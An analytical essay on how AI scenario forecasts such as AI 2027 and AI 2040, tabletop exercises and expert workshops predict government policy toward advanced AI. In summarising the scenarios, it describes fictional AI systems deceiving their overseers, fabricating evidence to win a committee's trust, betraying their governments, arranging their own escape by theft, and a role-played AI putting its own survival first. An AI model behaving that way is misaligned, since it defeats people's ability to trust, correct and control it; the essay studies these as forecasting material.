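The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress now happen in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system that may be deceiving them. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China is close behind. They think a pause would give up America's lead unless the government bombed DeepCent's datacentres or signed a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme to them. The chief executive proposes more safety training and monitoring, which would let work continue at almost full speed.

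The leak, the committee's creation and its vote all happen within one month. That is a very fast response, but the earlier steps make it more believable. By October the White House has a contract it can amend, and dozens of officials understand what Agent-4 is and have been frightened by the speed of progress for months. An administration that first learned of Agent-4 from a newspaper would have none of this and would probably take longer to respond.

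### How the two endings differ

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, but for opposite choices, so two members changing sides would reverse the decision.

| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Vote in October 2027 | Keep using Agent-4 | Slow down and reassess |
| Outside oversight | No outside researchers join; the committee gives the next system more autonomy | Several dozen outside researchers join, then hundreds more by January 2028 |
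| Computing power | The plan to take rivals' datacentres stays on paper | The President uses the Defense Production Act in November 2027 |
| Human diplomacy with China | The President rejects a generous Chinese offer in November 2027 | Talks in December 2027 produce nothing |
| US–China deal | 2029, between two AI systems that deceive both governments | July 2028, between an American system loyal to its makers and a Chinese one that is not |
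| Outcome | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 | People keep control of AI, but a small committee has enormous power |

In the race ending, the government stops making independent decisions soon after the vote. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 then learns what evidence would make the committee trust it and produces that evidence. By December, senior officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress consult it directly, most of them for hours a day. From this point, the policy forecast depends almost entirely on the AI's goals.

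The slowdown ending begins when OpenBrain quickly vets outside researchers, who question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so they contradict one another, and the company shuts Agent-4 down. It builds a replacement whose reasoning people can read, but the new system speeds up research by a factor of only 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

The safer choice uses up America's lead over China, so the President has a reason to use the plan he drew up in August. He persuades the leaders of five weaker AI companies to close their AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, and they and many of their staff join the merged project. They agree partly to keep some power and partly because they have less confidence in OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain has. In this scenario, slowing one company down leads to a larger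 government intervention than racing does.

AI 2027 acknowledges in its footnotes how much this relies on goodwill. In August it calls a forced transfer a potential "huge political and legal nightmare", and in November it avoids that problem by having the companies accept token payments and file no lawsuits. This is one of the least convincing steps in the policy thread. The executives might accept seats in the merged project as compensation, but their shareholders would get no seats and would have good reason to sue over chips sold for a token price.

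The merger also changes the committee, which now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President. The full committee must approve changes to the document that sets the AI's goals and rules. Every member can read the records of how the others use the AI, so nobody can secretly ask it for help against a colleague. During the 2028 election campaign, the opposition candidate demands that Congress take control instead, and the Vice President replies that Congress would be too slow. The committee gives both parties equal access to the AI, partly on principle and partly because someone might leak any favoritism.

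People do not negotiate a treaty on their own in either ending. In the race ending, China's leader fears both American power and his own AI, and offers major concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's executives argue against stopping while the United States is winning, and the President agrees. In the slowdown ending, the two governments consider a pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. They are already developing technology to enforce a deal, but neither wants to be seen giving in or trusts the other to comply. The United States instead tightens export controls again and requires every chip to carry tamper-resistant hardware that reports its location.

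In both endings, the United States and China eventually make a deal in which their AI systems design a new AI to enforce the agreement, and each country replaces its chips with ones that can run only that AI. In the race ending, this locks in the goals of two hostile systems. In the slowdown ending, the American system reports the negotiations honestly to the White House, while the Chinese one betrays its government. AI 2027 in effect forecasts that distrust will block any serious agreement until AI systems are good enough to negotiate and verify it. A treaty signed before then would count against this forecast.

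### Writing, scrapping and rewriting

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said he wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, and the three worked on all parts of the story for about nine more months. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security.

Like "What 2026 Looks Like", "AI 2027" was written one period at a time, with no ending chosen in advance. The team finished a draft, discarded it and started again many times. More than 100 people gave feedback, and tabletop exercises forced the team to be more specific about what each government and company would do.

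Starting again lets writers fix an early mistake once they see where it leads. But a finished draft is hard to change because each alteration affects everything after it, so the published story contained some assumptions that the team already doubted.

According to Lifland, the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the most important points, including how far the government gets involved. This suggests they would defend the forecast that the White House learns of the technology from the company, becomes steadily more involved and puts the race with China first. The type of contract and the committee's exact vote seem to be illustrations.

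AI 2027 offers less evidence for even its broad claims about governments than for its claims about technology. It has separate supporting forecasts of computing power, AI timelines, the speed of later progress, AI goals and security, but no equivalent study of how governments behave. Readers therefore can't trace the President's choices to data as they can the growth of OpenBrain's datacentres.

Two appendices to *AI 2027* explain why confidence should fall as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, the team mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. In 2027 AI begins to speed up its own development, which makes those trends much less reliable. The team's median guess is that AI goes from doing most of an OpenBrain engineer's job to surpassing everyone at everything within that year, but they think the change could plausibly be up to five times slower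 or faster. The second appendix covers the period from October 2027, when the team had to predict the strategy of systems smarter than themselves, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

The appendices concern technology, but this range also has large consequences for policy, because the sequence of policy events works only at close to the story's pace. If everything in 2027 took five times as long, the October committee would move to about the end of 2030, under a president elected in 2028. If everything went five times faster, OpenBrain would have Agent-4 by about the end of February, and the two months that staff have to obtain clearances would be longer than the whole crisis.

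The team found a good ending harder to write than a bad one. Lifland said they spent some time on a version in which people would be safe even if two or three months were not enough to make AI trustworthy. A longer pause required the United States and China to behave in ways the team found unrealistic, so they abandoned that version. In the published version, the researchers solve the problem in the few months they have, but they can't be confident that they have.

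This failure is evidence about the political assumptions, but only for a late starting point. By October 2027, China has stolen Agent-2 and is two months behind, and the United States has rejected its overtures. A scenario with a long pause might be far easier to write if the two governments began negotiating in 2026.

### One leading company or several

OpenBrain is so far ahead of its American rivals that the government has only one company to watch, one contract to amend and one obvious place to send extra computing power. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began in early 2024, and they assumed its lead would continue. They could see the gap narrowing before publication, but changing the story would have meant rewriting much of it. He now expects a closer race and thinks the team could have predicted it, because no single company was going to control most of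 the computing power.

Steven Veld, a researcher mentored by the AI Futures Project, wrote an alternative scenario in January 2026, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which three companies are close rivals and an untrustworthy AI deliberately lets China steal it. To officials, this would look the same as the February 2027 theft in AI 2027, but the usual response would be a mistake. They would retaliate against China and tighten defences against spies while overlooking the AI that had arranged its own escape.

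Close competition would change several policy events in AI 2027. Companies would release new systems sooner to keep up, so the public and Congress would know more and a leaked memo would shock them less. In July, the weaker companies fail to get regulation because the President has already backed OpenBrain. Three equally strong companies would each have influence over him. They might block one another's proposals, or all accept a rule that also bound their competitors.

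The Oversight Committee faces the largest problem because its power comes from a contract with OpenBrain, so a vote to slow down binds only that company. With two American companies weeks behind, the vote would let them take the lead unless the government also had a law or order covering the whole industry. The plan to pool computing power would also be harder, because nobody could say in advance which company should receive it.

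Lifland replies that a close race might not stay close. If officials came to rely on one company's AI and listened to its chief executive, that company could probably crush its competitors even with similar technology. A two-month lead also matters more when AI is improving very fast. And a company with better AI could outbid the others for chips, because each chip would be worth more to it.

This reply keeps the later part of the story plausible, but it makes the President's choice of which company to favour the crucial policy event to forecast. AI 2027 skips that choice by starting with a clear leader, so it offers little guidance on how he would choose or how the losing companies would fight back.

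Lifland doesn't think several companies would necessarily be safer. They could check one another's power, which would make it less likely that one small group ends up in charge. But they would race each other as well as China, and they don't trust one another.

### Congress, the courts and America's allies

In *AI 2027*, before October 2027, Congress does nothing that affects the outcome and the courts never appear. The team defends this in one footnote, arguing that both are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed.

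The claim about information is the strongest. All 50 officials who know Agent-2's full capabilities work for the executive branch, and Congress can't regulate a system it doesn't know about. This explanation fails once the *New York Times* publishes the memo. After that, the story depends on how fast events move, because the committee votes before the end of the month.

Congress passed Covid spending quickly, but it would find it harder to agree on stopping the country's most valuable technology than on sending money to people and businesses, especially with the intelligence agencies warning that China would win. Even in AI 2027's slowdown ending, Congress passes only a few payments to displaced workers. It also couldn't stop Agent-4 by refusing to fund the Pentagon contract, because OpenBrain has plenty of private money.

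Congress's deference to the President would depend on which party controls it. AI 2027 does not discuss the midterm elections of November 2026, although the majority party in each chamber controls that chamber's subpoenas. A chamber opposed to the President could have called OpenBrain's executives to testify in the spring of 2027, after the theft, and learned about Agent-2 months before the leak.

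AI 2027 also has the White House act alone on matters that usually involve the other branches. Expanding unemployment insurance normally takes a vote in Congress, and tapping an employee's phone normally takes a judge's order. The vote or the order may not have changed the result, but either would have made the secret harder to keep by alerting people outside the small circle that something unusual was happening at OpenBrain.

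America's allies are also uninformed. The EU is behind because OpenBrain hasn't released its best systems there, and the Five Eyes governments see only what Washington chooses to show them. When they learn the truth, they hold summits and accuse the United States of recklessness. In the slowdown ending, some European leaders also call for their own AI programme, but Europe cannot catch up.

A threat by allied governments to withhold next year's chips would not affect a decision due within weeks, because OpenBrain already has the chips it needs in October. Allies that wanted a pause could delay later supplies, since Taiwan's TSMC makes over 80% of American AI chips in the story and the most advanced chip factories depend on machines from ASML, a Dutch company. But Taiwan relies on the United States for protection against China.

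Passivity is therefore a reasonable forecast for a crisis that lasts a month but a poor one if it lasts several years. If progress were at the slow end of the team's own range, Congress would have time to hold hearings and pass laws, voters would have two or three elections to respond, and allies could use their hold over the chip supply.

### Could the story encourage a race?

An American official who reads in AI 2027 that China steals the best AI and ends up two months behind might conclude that the United States should move faster and refuse to negotiate. A Chinese official might notice that, in the scenario, the Pentagon plans to bomb China's datacentres. Each could then act in ways that make the scenario more likely.

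AI 2027 says in a footnote that some writers mix prediction with recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy. The team writes that it is "emphatically" not doing so and hopes the events it describes never happen. In an appendix, it adds that it thinks slowing down is the better choice at the branch point. These statements address the team's motives but don't settle what effect the story has, because readers can draw a lesson that the team rejects.

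The race ending gives officials little reason to hurry, because the American government chooses to go faster every time the question comes up, and almost everyone dies, Americans and Chinese alike. The team believed that companies were already racing. They had the impression, from talking with staff at leading AI companies, that most did not expect to slow down at all.

The slowdown ending is more open to the objection. In it, the United States pauses for a few months, takes over the computing power of the leading AI company's domestic rivals and resumes the race. The President rejects a compromise with China in favour of a strategy called "We win, they lose". The strategy succeeds, China's government falls in 2030, and the new world government is under obvious American control. A reader who wanted to justify racing could find more support here than in the ending where everybody dies, even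 though the team says people survive partly by luck.

Nobody has shown that AI 2027 changed any government's policy. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that he was disappointed by how few good alternative scenarios people wrote in response. More of them would weaken the objection that AI 2027 makes a race seem inevitable, because officials who had read several plausible scenarios would be less likely to assume that one must happen.

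## Exercises and workshops: how experts estimate what governments will do

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises to forecast what presidents and party leaders would do. Other researchers have held workshops where they asked policy specialists and professional forecasters for probabilities. An exercise can show how a government might react when a company or a foreign rival surprises it. A forecasting workshop gives a probability for one outcome but shows much less about how events would lead to it.

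### How the AI Futures Project runs its exercises

The current version of the AI 2027 tabletop exercise begins in January 2028. A leading American company has just built an AI system that works like a remote employee and codes as well as the company's best engineers, according to *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an invitation to one session from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance. Participants play the US government, the company's leaders, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AI systems. Each participant must do what their character would do, given what that character knows and wants, so someone who personally favours a pause should not order one while playing a president who would refuse.

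A turn takes about half an hour and covers one to three months. Sessions last three or four hours, which allows at most eight turns, or two years of events. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world, decides whether contested actions succeed and rolls dice when the outcome is uncertain. The probabilities in the game are this one person's quick guesses. For example, if he rules that a cyberattack works on a five or a six, he has given it a one-in-three chance.

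In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler describes playing the AI in a session with about a dozen other people, including a President, a chief of staff and one man who represented everybody working on AI safety. The session assumed that the AI's abilities would grow at the pace described in *AI 2027*, so it could not test that pace. The AI's values were set by dice roll. Adler's AI was not evil, but it had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. He pointed out that a real superintelligence would probably make better plans than he did. The later part of any session, when the AI is supposed to be smarter than everyone in the room, is therefore weak evidence about what would happen.

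The list of roles leaves out Congress, the courts, allied governments and rival companies, so they appear only if the facilitator, who is also running everything else, brings them in. *AI 2027* has much the same gap. The exercises behind the story may have used other roles, so the game did not necessarily cause the omission. But a player representing the Senate would have had a reason to object to its absence.

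*AI 2027* gives the number of exercises but not how often each decision came up, so a reader can't tell whether the White House set up an oversight committee in two of the runs or in twenty. The exercises did produce moves that a writer working alone might not have thought of. For example, in one AI Futures session, all the AI systems had goals of their own, and they refused to build smarter successors because they doubted they could control them.

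Two later variants show how much can depend on one role. In the first, the American president was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the players thought realistic. The humans won easily because the United States led a pause and China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. In the second, China's leaders had those qualities and everyone else behaved as usual. The AI systems won because China had too little computing power to bargain with, could not win over even Brazil, and had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. Each variant was played only once, so the evidence is weak, but the contrast suggests that a scenario in which the great powers agree to pause is incomplete unless it specifies which of them proposed it.

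### Which moves recur

Recurring behaviour is more fully documented for another game, Intelligence Rising, which researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed so that decision-makers could test their assumptions about AI. The *Intelligence Rising* page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) lists five versions, from an online role-play to a board game. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) drew on the experience of the people who had run the game.

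Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the companies in the game usually end up racing one another, and that they stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that believe they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful systems. The game's developers said they had grown more concerned about this over time. They also found that games could turn out very differently.

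Both patterns appear in *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain reassures officials and the Pentagon draws up plans to strike Chinese datacentres. The agreement between the games and the forecast is weaker evidence than it looks, because the people who design and play the games already know the forecasts. The Montréal invitation recommends *AI 2027* as background reading. A player who has just read that China steals the model will probably guard against theft or, if she is playing China, attempt it.

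RAND runs the largest series of exercises, and its *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds. Players act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the President on security, and a simulated National Security Advisor leads the meeting. RAND chooses crises that are serious in themselves and would also signal a larger change under way. The players discuss options from their staffs and then recommend a course of action to the President.

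RAND ran the "Two Moonshots" scenario from *Infinite Potential* six times. In it, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American AI company says it has crossed a threshold amounting to AGI and asks for direct government support. RAND ran another *Infinite Potential* scenario, "Robot Insurgency", four times. It involves a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls.

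Giving the same opening to several groups is better than running a single session because it separates a common reaction from one player's whim, but it still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If five of six groups advised the President to fund the company, an analyst who initially considered every probability from 0 to 100% equally likely would estimate a 75% chance that the next group would do the same, with a 90% interval from about 48% to 95%. This estimate applies only to another group of the same kind of players, not to the real cabinet.

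A game that ends with a committee's advice to the President also leaves out his decision, which can differ from the advice. In *AI 2027*, for example, the President turns down the boldest options his staff give him.

### How far a game can predict a government

The crises in most of these scenarios have not happened, so nobody can compare the games with reality. We can say more about how the players affect the result.

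In a 2024 game about a conflict in the Taiwan Strait, George Mason University's National Security Institute gave the same crisis to a human National Security Council and to one made up of AI systems. The institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024) reports that the humans concentrated on the most urgent problems and on large decisions. The AI council also proposed evacuation and humanitarian plans, a publicity campaign to win support for the American response, and an effort to counter Chinese propaganda, none of which the human team had considered. In the debriefing, the humans said they would probably have considered such options, and often adopted them, if staff or an AI assistant had suggested them during play.

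If no player in a game makes a particular move, that is poor evidence that a government wouldn't make it, because real leaders have departments full of people whose job is to bring them options, and a dozen players in a conference room don't. A move that someone does make is better evidence of what a government might do, since it shows that at least one informed person found it sensible under pressure.

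Games probably also make governments look faster than they are. Players give AI several hours of full attention, while a real president also has a budget, a war or an election to think about. And if each turn represents one to three months and players can act in every turn, the response lag can be no more than a few months unless the facilitator imposes a delay. A writer can reasonably use an exercise for the order of events but should get the dates elsewhere.

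### A day of scenarios in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They received a background paper in advance and discussed what each of five possible worlds in 2030 would mean for national security, without playing roles such as China or an AI company.

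In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota built their five scenarios from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how well people can control it, and how many developers are near the frontier. They use "ASI" to mean artificial superintelligence.

| Scenario for 2030 | Main consequences | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall: today's level, but easier to control | Rapid growth; misuse of AI | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
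| Precarious Precipice: advanced AI, short of AGI | Economic upheaval; people gradually lose their say in decisions | Manage the disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition: two or more controllable ASIs | Explosive growth; risk of a very fast war | Cooperate internationally to reduce the risk of conflict |
| Hyperpower: one controllable ASI | Explosive growth; risk of global tyranny | Cooperate so that ASI serves humanity |
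| Rogue ASI: at least one that nobody can control | Risk to human survival | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

Three of the five scenarios include superintelligence by 2030. The organisers chose the scenarios to draw attention to neglected risks and gave them no probabilities, so this count is not a forecast. They do say that a stall in AI progress looks unlikely at the current rate.

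The main finding was that governments must prepare for the whole range of possibilities, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants also raised far-reaching recommendations, including arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers and a worldwide ban on developing AGI until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. If the leading powers won't cooperate, Cass-Beggs and da Mota want other governments to lay the foundations of agreements that those powers could join later. This is roughly what a country in Canada's position can do, but few scenario timelines include any substantial action by such countries.

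These are statements about what governments should do, and not all participants or their employers endorsed them. The useful fact for forecasting policy is that by the spring of 2025 the office at the centre of a G7 government was taking superintelligence seriously enough to spend a day on it with its security officials. The summary came out in 2026, at least nine months later, which is longer than the eight months in *AI 2027* between the theft of Agent-2 and the creation of the Oversight Committee.

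### The 34% forecast of a government-led project

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that the US government will run an AGI project. Forecasting workshops can assign probabilities to claims like this. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour online workshop. The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 took part, six of them professional forecasters and five specialists in American AI policy. The specialists had worked at the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory, an intelligence research agency and the public-sector divisions of two AI companies.

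The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). After some training in giving honest ranges, each participant privately entered a forecast with reasons. They then saw everyone else's forecasts under pseudonyms, studied data on past technologies, argued in a moderated discussion and gave final answers, which the organisers averaged. The protocol is a variant of the Delphi method, but it does not push the group towards a consensus, which the organisers thought would give a false sense of certainty on such a hard question.

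The forecasts concern AIR-10, the organisers' name for the first system that speeds up AI research tenfold. Research here means work on algorithms and new designs, not the engineering of large training runs or better chips. In principle, one could test whether a system qualifies by giving some teams one week with it and others ten weeks without any AI from after 2022, then having judges compare the results without knowing which teams had used the system. If nobody runs that test, a panel of experts would decide whether the system qualifies.

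A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when to start and stop developing the model, acquires the finished model, and is free to deploy it. A project would not qualify if the White House got daily reports on the training run and could order a halt, but the company alone owned the result. Nor would it qualify just because a law obliged the company to hand over a copy of any model with military uses once training was complete. Much of what the forum post on soft nationalisation predicts would therefore count as private development.

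All the figures assume that someone in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by the end of 2035.

| Outcome | Average forecast | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Any government-led project builds it | 34% | The government controls development and acquires the model |
| Consortium | 14% | The government coordinates two or more laboratories, public or private |
| Single contractor | 9% | One company agrees to a contract and does the whole project |
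| Government laboratory | 4% | One government laboratory does the whole project |
| Nationalisation | 4% | The project starts in one company and moves to a government laboratory before it is complete |
| Legal compulsion | 3% | The government uses the law to force one company to build it |
| Military or intelligence control | 46% | Applies only if the project is government-led |

The average 90% interval around the 34% estimate runs from 11% to 61%. For these intervals, the organisers asked participants to imagine a perfectly rational forecaster with all the information anyone could gather, and to give the range in which that forecaster's estimate would probably fall.

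The smaller numbers are easy to misread because they cover narrow categories. The 4% for nationalisation covers only a government takeover of an AI company between the start of the final project and the completion of the model. An earlier takeover would count as a government laboratory, and a later one would not count at all. Two participants thought a later takeover was more likely, because officials might not realise what a training run would produce until they saw the results. The 3% for compulsion leaves out the most familiar use of the Defense Production Act, in which a company signs a contract willingly and the President then orders it to put that contract first. Such a project counts as a contractor's.

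The overall chance that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency controls the project that builds AIR-10 is also lower than 46%. Multiplying the 46% by the 34% gives roughly 16%, still assuming that an American developer gets there by 2035. A forecaster who gave that assumption a 60% chance would end up below 10%.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research is already running at 25 times its normal speed in August 2027, and the Oversight Committee does not exist until October. Under the definition, the story therefore belongs with the 66%, even though it ends with officials helping to run the company. Aschenbrenner's merged national effort would be a consortium, so the closest figure for it is 14%. That category is much broader than his forecast, since it covers any two laboratories working under government coordination and its deadline is years later than his. But he could be right that a government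 project will exist even if a private company builds AIR-10 first.

### What moved the participants, and what didn't

Four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, either because it trusts markets or because it lacks the expertise. Four thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before a slow-moving government could organise anything. Three expected the government to acquire a system after someone else had built it. One doubted that officials would even notice, expecting the government to "miss the ball on this in the early stages". But three cited national security as a reason to expect a larger government role, especially if China seemed about to match or overtake the United States.

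The coercive options came last because companies already want to build such a system, so there is little need to force them, and because employees who object could resign or go to a competitor. A consortium spares the government from picking a winner, and it might need coordination more than money from Congress. Five participants said that compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI. They gave no probability for this conditional forecast, and it would have been worth getting one.

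The historical data suggested a higher probability than the participants had given. The organisers sorted 35 American innovations into five groups and counted how many came from projects that met their definition. The share was 78% for megaprojects, 63% for ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% for technologies with both civilian and military uses, 40% for general-purpose technologies and 23% for past AI systems. A simple statistical model that treated the groups as equally informative gave 59%, with an interval from 21% to 88%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their forecasts slightly after seeing the data.

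They had some reason to hold back, because a government tends to lead a megaproject when nobody else can pay for it, and AI companies have found investors. The low figure for past AI systems reflects an industry that already exists. The choice between the groups affects the forecast more than any later calculation, and the forecaster can't settle it from the historical record. None of the 35 cases involved nationalisation as the organisers defined it.

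Discussion did little to bring participants' forecasts closer together. Initial forecasts explained about 90% of the variation in final ones, and the average interval was about 50 percentage points wide both before and after discussion. Final forecasts averaged 40% among the policy specialists and 28% among the forecasters. Forecasters of this kind have beaten subject experts on questions about the coming year, but there is little evidence for longer periods, and it comes from variables that change slowly. The evidence that Delphi-style methods work over decades comes from two studies.

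With only eleven people, one participant can also noticeably change the average. If one person's forecast moved from 10% to 54%, the average would rise by four percentage points, which is as much as the total probability the group gave to nationalisation. The ranking of the options is probably more reliable than the numbers, since participants largely agreed on the ranking even when their overall forecasts were far apart.

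The workshop took place before November 2026, when Lifland and his colleagues forecast a superhuman AI researcher between early 2027 and mid-2028. If they are right, a tenfold speed-up may be close, which strengthens the argument that government moves slowly. On that ground alone, 34% now looks too high. If the government has become more alarmed since the workshop, that would be a reason to raise the estimate again, although the government would still have to take control of a training run within about a year and a half.

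### Four worlds and one pause

In the spring of 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute tried to combine scenarios and probabilities in one process. The institute had just published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on the most advanced AI development, and the letter collected more than 25,000 signatures in five weeks. Metaculus brought together about 20 technical experts, policy experts and professional forecasters for two days.

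The organisers first sketched four possible states of the world in 2030, which differed in how fast AI takes off, whether one developer or several lead, and whether companies and countries cooperate or compete. Experts then named the developments that would push the world towards each state, and ranked them. For the top twenty or so, the group looked for policies the US government could adopt or steps the leading companies could take together, and turned these into forecasting questions.

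The workshop supplied some good resolution criteria for such questions. A developer was at the "forefront" if one of its training runs had used at least a tenth of the computing power of the run that produced transformative AI, the workshop's term for AI that changes the world. A "moderate catastrophe" was a disaster, or several within 30 days, that drew a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. That criterion is easy to check, but senior officials can express concern about almost anything, so an event that no one would call a catastrophe might meet it.

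One question concerned policies on AI hardware. The median forecast probability that more than ten developers would be at the forefront in 2030 was 51% under one policy scenario and 68% under the other. Officials can use that 17-point gap as an estimate of what their decision would change. However, only five or six people on average answered each question, and the organisers described the forecasts as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that new information could easily shift them. The hardware forecasts also can't be scored before 2030.

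The group working on the scenario "Pause Perdures" also wrote a story with dates, some of which have now passed. In the story, OpenAI develops GPT-5 in mid-2025. In 2026 a terrorist cell uses a model of that class to hack politicians' email and security cameras in five countries, and mixes genuine blackmail material with convincing fakes. Politicians resign, several people kill themselves, and the public outcry leads governments to cooperate on a pause. The United States then promotes a treaty banning training runs above about 10^28 operations, roughly 500 times *AI 2027*'s estimate for GPT-4. China objects at first but signs because it would otherwise lose access to AI chips.

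The story's date for the technology was very accurate, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but its geopolitics was not. In the story, China is at least five years behind and has not matched even GPT-4 by the time of the pause, whereas the 2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's essay puts the best Chinese models three to six months behind the leading private ones. This mistake makes the events that follow less plausible. The treaty works because China badly needs chips that America and its allies control, but by early 2026 Beijing was discouraging imports of Nvidia's H200. There has been no treaty, and no blackmail campaign on the scale the story describes.

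As with "What 2026 Looks Like", the writers predicted the next model better than they predicted the behaviour of states. The story also shows that a forecast of a treaty depended on a particular belief about Chinese technology, which could not be seen from the numbers in the same workshop or from a probability of a pause by 2030 alone.

### Putting crowd forecasts and exercises together

As a check on the 34%, the organisers of the workshop on the government's role looked at Metaculus in 2025, where forecasters gave a 13% chance that a government project would develop transformative AI first. The two numbers do not contradict each other, because the milestones and the rules for what counts as a government project differ. The Metaculus crowd may be larger than a panel of eleven, but a large crowd with no experience of the Pentagon can share the same blind spot. If the true probability is near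 either number, Aschenbrenner's confident prediction needs better support than he gave it.

A government project is a reasonable subject for a scenario despite the low estimates, because an event with a chance between one in eight and one in three deserves preparation. The organisers recommended work that would be useful whether or not the project happens, such as protecting model weights. They also worried that overconfident claims about an American project could prompt other countries to start their own.

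To combine the advantages of both methods, a forecaster could take a move that recurs in exercises and write resolution criteria for it. For example, suppose that by the end of 2028 a leading American company tells the White House that AI has made its research ten times faster. Will the government obtain, within 90 days, a contractual right to halt that company's training runs? The forecaster could then ask a panel this question twice, once assuming the best Chinese model is less than three months behind and once assuming it is more than a year behind.

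If the panel answered 30% and 10% (invented figures), the oversight contract would be unlikely in either case, so the writer of a scenario timeline who includes it should present it as one possibility among several. The writer should also establish the size of the Chinese gap before the company's executives reach the White House, because the contract's probability would depend on it.

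## Scenarios written to test policies: AI 2040 and the UK government's five futures

Fifteen months after publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, a scenario timeline that starts from a policy the group favours. It describes how the United States and China could agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Thomas Larsen led the project and wrote the scenario with five colleagues, including Kokotajlo and Lifland.

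AI 2040 is closest to a long conditional forecast. The team wants governments to adopt Plan A but does not expect them to, and predicts what would happen if they did. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that in the story, the American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else follows their own interests and cheats when that benefits them.

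The rule is hard to apply to single events. In the story, Canada agrees to host Chinese datacentres, and a reader can't easily tell whether this is a forecast of Canadian politics or an aspiration. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that Richard Ngo, who criticised the drafts, made this objection to the whole framing. Larsen answered by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

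### From the 2028 election to 2040

The fullest outside account of the sequence is Hamamoto's (2026) *What Is AI 2040?*, an explainer on a Japanese consultancy's website. He wrote it with AI help and checked it against the original. Figures differ between accounts because the team has kept revising the scenario.

| Year | What happens in the story | Limits on AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes an AI Transparency Act | None that changes the race |
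| 2028 | AI dominates the presidential election; datacentres under construction cost twice the US military budget | None |
| 2029 | The US and China reach an agreement, and most other countries join by the end of the year | All new training stops, but existing models keep running |
| 2030 | Research restarts in the open; without the agreement, AI would have fully automated AI research this year | A ceiling on capability, which the two countries raise together |
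| 2032 | Real GDP grows by about 50% in one year | The ceiling keeps rising |
| 2035 | AI matches the top human experts in every field | Capability growth stops again |
| 2040 | Governments hand more and more institutions over to AI, until people could no longer shut it down | Regulators gradually loosen the limits, and a careful move to superintelligence begins |

The countries that join form a body called the Consortium, which settles on four principles in 2030. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo explained them:

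- **Buy time.** AI research continues at an ordinary pace, with no period in which AI rapidly improves itself.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models and what they do in their research datacentres. Customers' conversations stay private.
- **Spread AI widely.** Other companies and countries catch up with the leaders. Kokotajlo expects this to follow from the first two principles.
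- **Keep progress reversible.** If the agreement fails, the world should return roughly to where it stood before.

The final date is the least firm. Alexander says the rapid advance begins soon after 2040 in the scenario only to keep the story moving, and that people should wait until 2100 if the AI systems say they need that long to make superintelligence safe.

The policy events depend on the 2030 date, which is an assumption about AI capabilities. It was Larsen's median when the project began. Kokotajlo expected full automation sooner, and told Rodriguez and Cox that his median was the end of 2028. In November 2026, Lifland and his colleagues published a forecast with a still earlier date. If that forecast is right, the 2028 election comes too late to create the conditions for an agreement, and the president already in office has to negotiate it.

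### Why Washington and Beijing would sign

Repeated scares, like the one over Anthropic's Mythos model in 2026, convince American officials that they are losing control of events. Their analysts keep warning that China would take the lead if the United States slowed down alone. The presidential candidates therefore debate what to do about the race, and the winner, whom the story does not identify, carries out the policy he or she argued for. The new president proposes joint regulation in 2029, and China accepts.

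The team took care to give China three motives for accepting, because its own rule does not allow it to assume that a rival will be wise. Chinese leaders share the Americans' fears about job losses, social disruption and AI that nobody can control. They are also behind, so an enforced tie would improve their position. And they worry about what the United States might do to them if it built superintelligence first.

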